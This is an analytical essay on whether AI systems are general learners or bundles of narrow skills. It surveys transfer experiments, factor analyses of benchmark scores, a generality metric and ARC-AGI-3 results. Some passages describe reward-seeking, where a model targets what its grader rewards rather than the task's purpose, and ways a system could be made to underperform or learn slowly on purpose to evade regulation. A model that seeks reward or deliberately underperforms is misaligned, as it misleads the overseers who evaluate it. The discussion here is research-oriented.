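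|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 81.0 | 65.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 81.7 | 62.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 43.4 | 43.4 | 46.5 | 10.1 |
| Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 76.3 | 25.5 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the programming score by 24.4 points, three times the gain in mathematics. It also greatly improved answers to open-ended requests, though adding chat to the training improved them further. The science score did not change when an automatic checker graded the mathematics answers, but it rose to 49.0 when a model graded them. Transfer therefore depends on how developers reward a model as well as on what they train it to do.

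Some of these changes may have little to do with competence. GPQA questions offer four answers, so guessing should give about 25%. A score of 10.1% suggests that the copy trained on worked solutions often failed to answer in the expected form. Similarly, part of the 24.4-point gain in programming could come from the base model learning to finish an answer properly. Cheng and colleagues tried to limit this problem by training each copy until its scores leveled off and by confirming the results on the larger model, which is better at following instructions.

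Transfer can also be negative. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics helped with puzzles but often reduced performance in coding, unlike the large gain for Qwen3. Training on code improved a model that already followed instructions on most other tasks, but a base model picked up the rigid format of code, which made it hard for the graders to find its answers to other questions.

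Advocates of a general ability can point to broader successes. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) cites DeepSeek-R1, which was very good at creative writing although most of its reinforcement learning had been in reasoning. It also cites a study in which reinforcement learning on mathematics helped across a wide range of general domains, while imitating mathematical solutions gave only limited help. The Qwen3 results above support the same view. A model that has to find its own solutions may learn habits that are useful in many subjects, such as checking a result.

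Together, the experiments make it unlikely that a single network is purely a bundle of separate skills, at least in subjects that pretraining covers well. They are also evidence against a single ability that any training improves. Some of D's 40 competences therefore probably support one another, but they would help D least in an unfamiliar domain such as pipe-organ repair.

### Whether variety produces general strategies

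Most of these experiments trained models in one or two domains. Leading developers now train models in thousands of environments, and that much variety might produce a general ability. Patel's objection to Chollet, that the training that gives a model skills may also teach it to learn, is therefore stronger now than it was in 2024.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) puts part of this argument in mathematical form. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that, whether or not it serves the task's purpose.

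A much simplified example shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose training lasts 1,000 rounds, divided equally among the environments. Each environment has a trick that works only there, while a general strategy works in all of them. At the start, the model is 1,000 times less likely to use the general strategy than the trick. A strategy's weight, meaning how readily the model uses it, doubles with every 50 rounds in which the strategy can earn rewards.

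| Environments | Doublings for each trick | Doublings for the general strategy | Weight of the general strategy compared with a trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1/1,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | About equal |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 33 times as great |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 262 times as great |

The trick stays ahead of the general strategy when there is only one environment, but with ten, each environment's trick gets only 100 of the 1,000 rounds of practice, while the general strategy gets all of them.

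An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to a similar conclusion about reward-seeking. Sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if the model was initially very unlikely to seek reward, but the lower that initial probability is, the more varied the training has to be.

The example assumes that whatever a model learns about the general strategy in one environment carries over completely to the rest. If nothing carried over, the general strategy would get only as many doublings as each trick, and its weight would stay at 1/1,000 however many environments there were. In the transfer experiments, learning carried over between some domains and hardly at all between others, so variety should help a strategy most where the environments have enough in common for learning to carry over.

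Apollo Research reports that it checked the framework on several training setups. Evidence about reward-seeking is mixed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI that used invented documents to teach a model what its grader and another authority each like. In the original experiment, versions of the model from later in a reinforcement learning run sided more with the grader. vigji did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with well-documented training. Both experiments compared stages of training and did not vary the number of environments, so neither directly tests the prediction about variety.

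Even if the prediction is right, a model can have a general strategy without being a general learner. Looking for clues about its grader may work in many environments, but it won't help the model learn to repair an organ. Other habits might help, such as reading the documentation first, or trying a small change and checking the result. These are useful in almost any environment, so the same reasoning suggests that varied training should favor them too. A network with enough of these habits could learn from the manuals as B does. Developers who set out to build D by training one domain after another might therefore end up with B.

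### How to find out what variety caused

A developer could test this by training several copies of the same base model with the same total amount of practice. One copy would practice in five domains, another in 20 and another in 40. The developer would then give each copy a manual in a domain that none of them had practiced, and measure how well it did. Invented scores show what each explanation predicts:

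| Domains practiced | If training produced separate skills | If variety produced a general ability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 20% |
| 20 | 20% | 35% |
| 40 | 21% | 55% |

All the copies need the same total amount of practice, because otherwise the third might do better simply from having trained longer. Cheng and colleagues did not design their experiment to answer this question. The copy they trained on all six domains had six times as many examples as each of the others, and they tested only domains it had practiced.

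The choice of the new domain matters just as much. A model that has practiced contract law may do well in property law because the two are similar, and a larger set of practice domains is more likely to include one similar to any new domain. *GDPevo* (2026), a test of whether agents improve with experience on business tasks, notes that if the training tasks demonstrate the exact procedure the test requires, improvement may only mean that the agent reused a template. If training and test have nothing in common, a failure to improve doesn't show that the agent cannot learn. *GDPevo* therefore spreads individual rules over five training tasks and combines them in new ways in five test tasks from the same business.

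Pretraining is harder to control. A base model's pretraining text may include hundreds of organ manuals, so an improvement could come from drawing out knowledge the model already had. The developer could search the pretraining text for the subject, or use a domain invented after pretraining ended. Giving every copy a little practice with the answer format, as in the experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, would prevent low scores caused only by answering in the wrong form.

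Companies that distill specialists could run a cheaper experiment. A company that has distilled a student from twelve teachers, one of them for mathematics, could distill a second student from the other eleven and compare both students with the base model on mathematics. If the second student were no better than the base model, the first student's gain would have depended on the mathematics teacher. If the second student showed most of that gain, training in the other domains would have produced it.

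## What correlated scores across domains show

Experiments that reveal where a model's breadth came from require access to its training. Test scores are easier to get, and they show how performance is correlated across domains, which a domain count leaves out. If models that do well in law usually do well in chemistry too, one ability may lie behind both. People's test scores are correlated in the same way, and psychologists have argued about this inference for more than a century.

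### Spearman's common factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A correlation measures this tendency on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that neither tends to rise or fall with the other. Correlations between human mental tests average about 0.45 to 0.50, according to Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023).

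Spearman proposed that a single variable, *g*, for general intelligence, accounts for these correlations. In his model, a person's score on test *i* is

$$x_i = \lambda_i g + e_i$$

Here *e*ᵢ is everything in the score that is specific to test *i*, and λᵢ, the test's loading, is how strongly the score depends on *g*. If the scores and *g* all have a variance of 1 and the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between tests *i* and *j* is λᵢλⱼ. Two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 correlate at 0.48. In this example, *g* accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in one test and 36% in the other, an average of 50%. For human intelligence tests, the average is usually 40–60%, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*.

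Statisticians call a variable like *g* a common factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes this statistical regularity from the claim that a single mental capacity causes it. Researchers can establish the regularity from scores alone, but they need further evidence to show a cause. Spearman believed there was one, which he thought of as mental energy.

### Factor analyses of language models

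Ilić and Gignac applied the same methods to language models. They collected scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The 12 tests covered subjects such as history, medicine and mathematics. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, well above the human figure. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower abilities beneath the general ability but found only one narrower ability, which combined knowledge and reading.

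Other studies have found similar patterns. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed 19 tasks from one collection of hard problems. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers ten widely used tests, and Krakauer tracked the correlations over time.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance the main factor explains | Authors' interpretation |
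|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | A general ability, which may be intelligence or only achievement |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% | Mostly a stand-in for model size |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% | "General capability" |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | A general factor that weakened as companies specialized |

The percentages are not strictly comparable. Kearns's figure is a share of the variance that all his factors explain together, while the others are shares of the total variance. The percentages also depend on the number of tests. With five completely unrelated tests, each component would still explain 20%. The choice of tests and models can also change the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić and Gignac's single factor with an earlier study that found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modeling.

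Model size explains part of the correlation. When Kearns controlled for parameter count, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about as high as the correlation between tests given to people. Parameter count accounts for slightly less than half of the variation in the main factor. Kearns therefore goes too far in calling that factor a proxy for size.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 models on six tests and also found a general factor that rises with model size. Each test had its own smaller factor too. The instruction-following factor depended almost entirely on how developers had tuned the model and hardly at all on its size, so developers could raise that score separately.

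Release dates also inflate the correlations, because early models were bad at nearly everything and later ones are better at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed this trend, the main factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. The share was 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes this decline to companies pursuing different specialties, but the explanation is tentative because each group contained only seven models.

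Krakauer also subtracted the common factor from the scores and found that seven of the ten pairs of tests then correlated negatively. He infers that skills trade off, with knowledge, for example, coming at the expense of coding. Most of this result comes from the arithmetic. His factor is close to a plain average of the five tests, and a model that scores above its own average on one test must score below it on another. With five tests, this constraint alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24.

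### Thomson's alternative

According to *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009), the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson realized as early as 1914 that Spearman's data did not require a general factor. Thomson imagined that the mind contains many small, independent elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a random selection of them.

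Suppose there are *N* elements. Each varies from person to person with a variance of 1, and strength in one says nothing about strength in another. A test draws each element with probability *p*, and a person's score is the sum of the elements drawn. The correlation between two tests follows in three steps:

1. Each test contains about *Np* elements, so its scores have a variance of *Np*.
2. The two tests share about *Np*² elements. Only shared elements make the scores vary together, so the covariance is *Np*².
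3. The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance:

$$r = \frac{Np^2}{Np} = p$$

With 1,000 elements and *p* = 0.5, each test uses about 500 elements, and any two tests share about 250. Their scores correlate at 250 ÷ 500, or 0.5, which is close to the average correlation between human tests, although the model contains no general ability.

If the tests draw different proportions, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the same steps give a correlation of √*p*₁ × √*p*₂. This has the same form as Spearman's λ₁λ₂, with the square root of each proportion in place of the loading. A factor analysis of Thomson's tests would therefore yield a single common factor. *Measuring mental capacity* concludes that the two models are statistically indistinguishable but imply radically different views of how the brain works.

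Tredoux (2025) objects that Thomson's model is purely illustrative and reduces to Spearman's ideas from another starting point. Thomson himself denied that it described how the mind physically works. The objection is partly right, because people who are strong in most of the elements will do well on most tests, and anyone predicting their scores could treat the total as a general ability. Still, raising *g* in Spearman's model raises the score on every test that depends on it, while strengthening one element in Thomson's model helps only on the tests that use that element.

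Tests for language models probably overlap a good deal. A law exam and a chemistry exam both require a model to read English, follow instructions and perhaps choose among four options. Tests that shared 73% of their elements would produce the average correlation that Ilić and Gignac found. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reports a median correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between tests in different categories. Either overlap or a general ability combined with narrower ones would explain the difference.

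In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, the mutualism model, in which abilities start out independent and help one another grow. A child who reads better can learn more mathematics. Suppose each of two abilities settles at its own limit plus a quarter of the other's level. If the limits are unrelated and vary equally, the abilities will correlate at 2 × 0.25 ÷ (1 + 0.25²), or 0.47. Transfer between domains could produce a correlation in language models in the same way. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, for example, improved Qwen3's programming.

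### How budgets make bundles look general

Thomson's tests share elements and van der Maas's abilities help one another, but scores can correlate even when neither happens. Suppose five companies each sell a bundle like System A, whose components have no data, code or training in common. The companies differ in how much they can spend, and each divides its budget equally among its components. More money generally buys a better component, with some luck in each domain. The scores might look like this:

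| Company | Budget per component | Contract law | Organic chemistry | Woodwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | 45 | 40 | 50 |
| 2 | $2 million | 50 | 60 | 45 |
| 3 | $3 million | 65 | 55 | 60 |
| 4 | $4 million | 65 | 70 | 75 |
| 5 | $5 million | 75 | 75 | 70 |

Scores in law and chemistry correlate at 0.82, law and woodwork at 0.84, and chemistry and woodwork at 0.72. A single component explains about 86% of the variance, more than in most of the studies of real models. The common factor is the size of each company's budget, and nothing inside any of the products connects law with chemistry.

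In general, if budgets contribute a variance of *V*_b to every score and everything specific to a domain contributes *V*_e, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{V_b}{V_b + V_e}$$

A correlation of 0.73 needs only a budget variance 2.7 times as large as the domain-specific variance.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* illustrates the same problem with two imaginary worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they do so because customers want models with many abilities. The scores look roughly the same in both worlds.

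Epoch AI's own analysis found one component that explained about half the variance. A second, much smaller component was on the border of statistical significance, and the article calls it "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models ranked highest on it because they were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics.

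A researcher who knew the budgets could compare companies that spent the same amount. The correlation should disappear among those companies if their systems are bundles, but remain if it came from differences in a shared ability. Kearns's adjustment for model size is a rough version of this comparison, and much of the correlation remained after it. But parameter counts leave out what developers spent on data, training and environments, so the remaining 0.48 could still reflect differences in spending.

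A company can enlarge A's law model without affecting its chemistry model, but enlarging a language model adds capacity for both subjects. The effect of size on language-model scores therefore partly reflects a real connection between subjects inside each model. That doesn't show that the model has one ability, because the extra capacity could also hold more separate skills.

### A population and a single system

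A common factor describes how the members of a group differ from one another. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* points out that *g*-theory treats this statistical result as an ability within each person. That inference can fail, as it does for the five companies, where the factor is strong across products but absent inside each one. A group of general learners can also show no common factor. If a regulator tested 100 identical copies of System B, each a general learner, all would get the same scores, so there would be no differences to correlate.

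The result also depends on which systems are tested. The studies above cover language models, which developers usually build for many purposes. Adding chess engines, which would fail every test of law, history or coding, would tend to raise the correlations, as including weak early models does, even though the language models would be the same.

Researchers can't use a common factor to tell A from B either, because they calculate each system's factor score from its test results, which are the same for both.

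If law and chemistry scores correlate strongly among products on the market, a regulator can use one to predict the other and may be able to test fewer domains. The prediction could fail for a product unlike those in the sample, or after companies begin to specialize.

### Hernández-Orallo's measure of generality

A measure of one system's generality should not depend on which other systems are in the sample. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, propose such a measure, based on task difficulty. They consider a system fully general if it solves every kind of task up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it. A specialist solves hard tasks in its own field but fails easy ones elsewhere.

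Let ψ(*h*) be the share of tasks of difficulty *h* that a system solves. Its capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve, and *M* gives more weight to success on harder tasks:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh \qquad M = \int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

From these come the spread, *S*, and its inverse, generality, Γ:

$$S = \sqrt{2M - \Psi^2} \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

For a given capability, the spread is smallest when all the successes are on the easiest tasks.

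Suppose a test has four domains with one task at each of four levels of difficulty, and each level covers one unit of the difficulty scale. Three imaginary systems each solve eight of the 16 tasks:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything in two domains | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Solves mostly easy tasks | 100% | 75% | 25% | 0% | 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
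| Solves all tasks at levels 1 and 2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2 | 0 | Infinite |

For the specialist, *M* is 4, so the spread is √(8 − 4), or 2. The formula detects the specialist without using the names of the domains, because two neglected domains leave half of the easiest tasks unsolved.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to people, animals and software. In one experiment, 496 people solved 23 mazes. No single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance, yet some people scored as very general on the new measure. In another, 48 people and 12 programs completed series of letters. Two programs that used arithmetic progressions solved some difficult series but missed easier ones with other patterns, so they scored as highly capable but less general than most of the people.

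The results depend on how the tester measures difficulty. Among 419 programs that classify iris flowers, the most general was a kind of decision tree under one measure of difficulty and a different kind of program under another. A regulator would find difficulty harder to measure, because contract law and organic chemistry have no obvious common scale. The regulator could call a task difficult if few systems solve it, but then the result would again depend on which systems were included. Researchers at the European Commission use capability profiles, which keep different abilities separate.

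Even with a perfect scale, A and B could get the same scores. Suppose each of the regulator's 50 domains has tasks at the same four levels, and both systems solve levels 1 to 3 in their 40 domains and nothing else. Each system solves 80% of the tasks at each of the first three levels. Capability is 0.8 × 3, or 2.4, and *M* is 3.6. The spread is √(7.2 − 5.76), or 1.2, so both have a generality of about 0.83. If the regulator tested only the 40 domains that A covers, A's spread would be 0 and its generality infinite, even though it is a bundle.

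Hernández-Orallo and colleagues anticipate this limit by distinguishing actual generality, based on the skills a system already has, from potential generality, based on what it can learn. They measure only actual generality in their experiments, but say their formulas also work for potential generality if the tasks involve learning under controlled conditions. For example, the regulator could give both systems manuals for unfamiliar trades and rank the trades by how much there is to learn.

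A would fail all of these tasks, so its capability and spread would both be 0. The formula would then give it infinite generality, so the regulator would have to look at capability as well as generality. B's capability would be above 0 as soon as it learned one of the trades.

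## Tests that separate systems with the same domain count

Because Systems A, B, C and D pass the same 40 domains, a tester who wants to tell them apart has to change something and watch how each system responds. The tester can introduce a new domain, limit how much a system may practice, combine two domains in one task, or take away part of the system. The table gives illustrative results for all four systems, in the cost units used earlier:

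| Illustrative result | System A | System B | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domains passed on the regulator's list | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| New domains passed after one day, out of 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| New domains passed after two weeks, out of 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Resources spent on the ten new domains | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Tasks combining two domains passed on the first day, out of 20 | 3 | 14 | 3 | 8 |
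| Domains lost when the tester disables the part most used for contract law | 1 | 12 | 1 | 4 |

### Domains created after the system is frozen

The most direct test uses subjects that didn't exist when the developers finished their work:

1. The company hands over the system, including any software that helps it add domains, such as C's builder. From then on its engineers cannot touch it, though the system may still change itself.
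2. The regulator's staff invent ten domains. One might be the customs code of a fictional port, with its own classes of goods and its own exemptions.
3. Each system receives a manual and 50 worked examples for each domain.
4. After a fixed period, each system answers new questions, with pass marks that the regulator set in advance.

A passes none, because its router has no suitable component and nobody is allowed to build one. B studies the material and passes six. D passes one, perhaps the customs code, which resembles the tax law it trained on. If B and D were equally good learners and their seven passes were split between them by chance, B would get six or more about 3% of the time. Ten domains are therefore enough for a fairly clear result when the difference is this large, but not when the scores are six and four.

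Invented domains are better than obscure real ones, which pretraining may already have covered. But an invented domain can still be too similar to an existing one. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a practical check for such overlap in a test made up of small computer games. The check is whether a single program can solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If each game needs 300 lines and one 300-line program can solve both, the games are probably too similar. This check doesn't work for a customs code, which no such program can solve, so the regulator would have to rely on judgment.

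A developer could defeat the test by secretly passing difficult requests to human staff, but the regulator can prevent this by running the system on sealed computers. It is harder to stop a developer from guessing what kinds of domain the regulator will invent. The developer could generate thousands of fictional rulebooks and train D on them until D passed every domain of that kind, although D still couldn't learn an unfamiliar craft. The regulator would need people with varied backgrounds to invent new domains for every round.

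If generality brings stricter rules, some companies will want their systems to fail these tests. B's makers could submit a copy with its learning switched off, which would look just like A. The regulator should therefore test the most capable version the company runs, even if it keeps that version in the laboratory.

### Learning curves under equal limits

The tester can measure how quickly each system learns by scoring it after 0, 5, 10, 25 and 50 examples, giving every system the same time and computing power. A pass after 50 examples doesn't show this. A's score stays the same throughout. B's might rise from 20% to 50% after ten examples and to 75% after all 50, while D's might rise only from 20% to 35%.

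All three limits are necessary. With unlimited examples, a system can fill in a table, as the lender did with its loan decisions. With unlimited computing power, it can test a huge number of candidate answers against the examples. The starting score matters too, because a system that begins at 60% already has relevant knowledge and may need only a few examples to pass.

C's result depends on the time limit. Its builder needs about a week to make a specialist, so after one day C still looks like A. After two weeks it has passed the tests in six new domains, as many as B, at twice the cost. That delay might matter a great deal to a hospital facing a new disease, but a regulator who wants to know what a product will cover next year should allow two weeks and treat C like B.

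Another way to separate B from C is to give them related domains in sequence. B might need 50 examples for the first fictional customs code but only 15 for the fifth, because it has learned how such codes work. A builder that starts from scratch would need 50 every time. But if C's builder reuses its earlier specialists, C will also need fewer examples for later codes. B and C would then differ in behavior only in speed and price, and a regulator would have little reason to treat the whole of C as narrow.

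Developers can cheat by training a system on similar material beforehand, which raises its starting score, or by hiding some of the computing power it uses, for example by having it call a larger model elsewhere. They can also make it learn slowly on purpose. The tester can limit what happens during the test but has to trust the developer's records of what happened before it.

### How ARC-AGI-3 measures learning

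ARC Prize's tests are the best-known attempt to measure learning on new tasks. The first two versions used puzzles with colored grids. People needed about 30 seconds for an average puzzle in the first version and about 300 in the second. Every puzzle was different, but the format was always the same, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper presents evidence that models had seen the format many times. The puzzle files represent colors by numbers. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received only these numbers, in a prompt that didn't mention the test or the color code, but it wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta.

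The third version, from March 2026, consists of games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors, has a few keys and an undo button, and can sometimes click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, so the player has to experiment. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. There are 25 public games for demonstration and 110 private ones, which are harder and deliberately different.

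Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all. The testing involved 486 people, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people needed on their first try. For each level, it is

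$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where *a* is the system's number of actions and *h* is roughly the median among people who completed the level. If people needed 10 actions and the system took 20, it scores 25%, and if it took 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths. A system that matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or 47%.

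The human baseline leaves out people who gave up on a level, so 100% means playing about as efficiently as a typical successful player. The formula doesn't count thinking time, so a model can reason for an hour before each move without losing points. The score therefore measures how much experience the model needs, but not how much computing power.

When the test was released, the best of the four models that ARC Prize listed scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% four months later, and the leading models have since nearly solved the test. In the table below, the highest scores for the three newer models come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and their scores with the standard harness come from Faisal. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model and stores information for later use.

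| Model | Date (2026) | Score with the standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in one run, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected AI systems to keep needing far more exploration than people, even in games they solved.

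Astra still costs much more than a person. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games in that private set. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses, so Astra cost about 27 times as much per game, although it needed less experience. The run with the standard harness cost $26,098 but scored lower.

Astra's behavior also shows how similar B and C can become. When ARC Prize let it write and run code, it built new tools for each game. In one maze game, it wrote a program to find paths, then another for combat and a third to predict how the guards would move. This broad model built narrow components for a task that was new to it, much as C's builder does, but within a single game.

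### What counts as preparation

The large gap between the two columns of scores started a dispute about how to test a model fairly. The standard harness carries only the model's written notes from one move to the next. A provider adapter, which uses the developer's own memory features, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued for features of this kind in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the official test. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it used a standard setup, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter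 and reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored with maximum effort in the standard harness.

The standard harness is better for comparing models under identical conditions. The adapter is a reasonable choice for deciding whether a product is a general learner, because memory that works the same way for every task is part of how a system learns. A fair test of System B would likewise let it keep what it had worked out from one step to the next.

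Preparation for the games themselves, however, can make scores misleading. A harness that replays recorded human moves scores 100% on the public games without learning anything, so ARC Prize does not put public scores on its official leaderboard. Subtler preparation can mislead too. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses while they could see only three of the public games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one other game but stayed at 0% on another. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system AVO raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. A tester could find out how much of such a gain is specific to the games by running the same system, unchanged, on an unrelated task, such as the fictional customs code.

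Private games don't fully solve this problem, because a developer can prepare by training on thousands of invented games of the same kind. The annual ARC competition suggests how much deliberate preparation can achieve. Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, according to Faisal. A year earlier, it won the preview contest with 12.58% on a smaller set of games. On ARC-AGI-2, a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That model is very unlikely to have a chatbot's breadth, since DeepSeek's V4-Flash is more than 3,000 times its size. A narrow system can evidently get at least part of a score on these tests.

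A model can do well on one ARC test and poorly on the next. ARC Prize lists Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 81.7% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.8% on the same tests. Developers may have trained these models on grid puzzles, or the games may require exploration and memory that the puzzles don't. Either way, a regulator who took the puzzle scores alone as evidence of a general ability to learn would have wrongly expected these models to do well on the games.

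The leading models do well on both, which is much better evidence. The evidence would be even stronger if their developers published what game-like material they used in training. ARC Prize does not regard Astra as AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Its next test, planned for early 2027, is meant to require new ideas.

### Tasks that need several domains at once

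To test whether a system can combine what it knows, the regulator first confirms that it passes the tests in two domains separately, then sets tasks in which facts from one domain change the right answer in the other. The license for a new solvent is one such task. The regulator should choose the pairs of domains after the handover, when the company can no longer build a component for each of the 780 pairs.

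A system that combined its knowledge perfectly would still fail some tasks. If it gets the legal part and the chemical part each right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get both right in 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of tasks. Only a score well below 81% suggests that the system has trouble combining the two.

In the illustrative table, A passes three of 20 such tasks because its router sends each one to a single specialist. B passes 14, or 70%, which is close to what its separate skills predict. D passes only eight because it practiced its subjects separately. C starts at three, like A. Its builder could improve it by making specialists for the pairs, but it would need a great many.

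A company could prepare for the test by training its system on common pairs, such as law with medicine. It could also add a coordinator that splits tasks and passes questions between specialists. Testing unusual pairs would show whether the coordinator handled only familiar ones. If it handled any pair the regulator could think of, the product really could combine its knowledge, even though each specialist was narrow. The regulator can also spoil the test by writing tasks that split into two halves, because A could pass by answering each half separately.

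ARC-AGI-3 includes a small version of this test, because its later levels combine mechanics the player has just learned. A high score shows that a model can combine new ideas within one game, but combining legal and chemical knowledge may be harder than combining two rules of the same game.

### Close variants of a question

A simpler way to check whether a system has learned a method is to change the question slightly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does this with 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families. Each family has one original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

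The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and given four chances, they could solve every family. But when Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the average for these five fell to 85.8%. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%, and the weakest of the 12 models in the paper's main chart scored 18.6%.

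Random errors explain part of this drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴). The lower figure therefore doesn't mean that the best models have a separate rule for each wording. They solved every family at least once, so they seem to have the necessary abilities but use them unreliably. Visual perception was involved in 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than it did with text.

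Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the resulting failure rate overstates how often models fail at simple tasks in general.

Close variants of a question are good for exposing stored answers. A table containing the answer to the original coffee-mug question will fail when the number of mugs changes. But System A's specialists aren't tables, and one that specializes in counting objects could pass every variant of that question. Each exam question targets one basic skill, so the exam doesn't test whether a system can combine domains or learn a new one. System B could also do badly on the exam, because a system can learn quickly and still be careless. A regulator can use the results to judge how far to trust a skill the system already has.

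### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Kelly and colleagues contrast these elementary failures with recent successes in mathematics. The greatest came on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. It was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

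For 167 years, nobody knew how to prove the hypothesis, so no developer could have put the solution in the training data or written a rule for it. This meets the main condition for developer-aware generalization and is very strong evidence that Claude can go well beyond its developers' mathematical knowledge.

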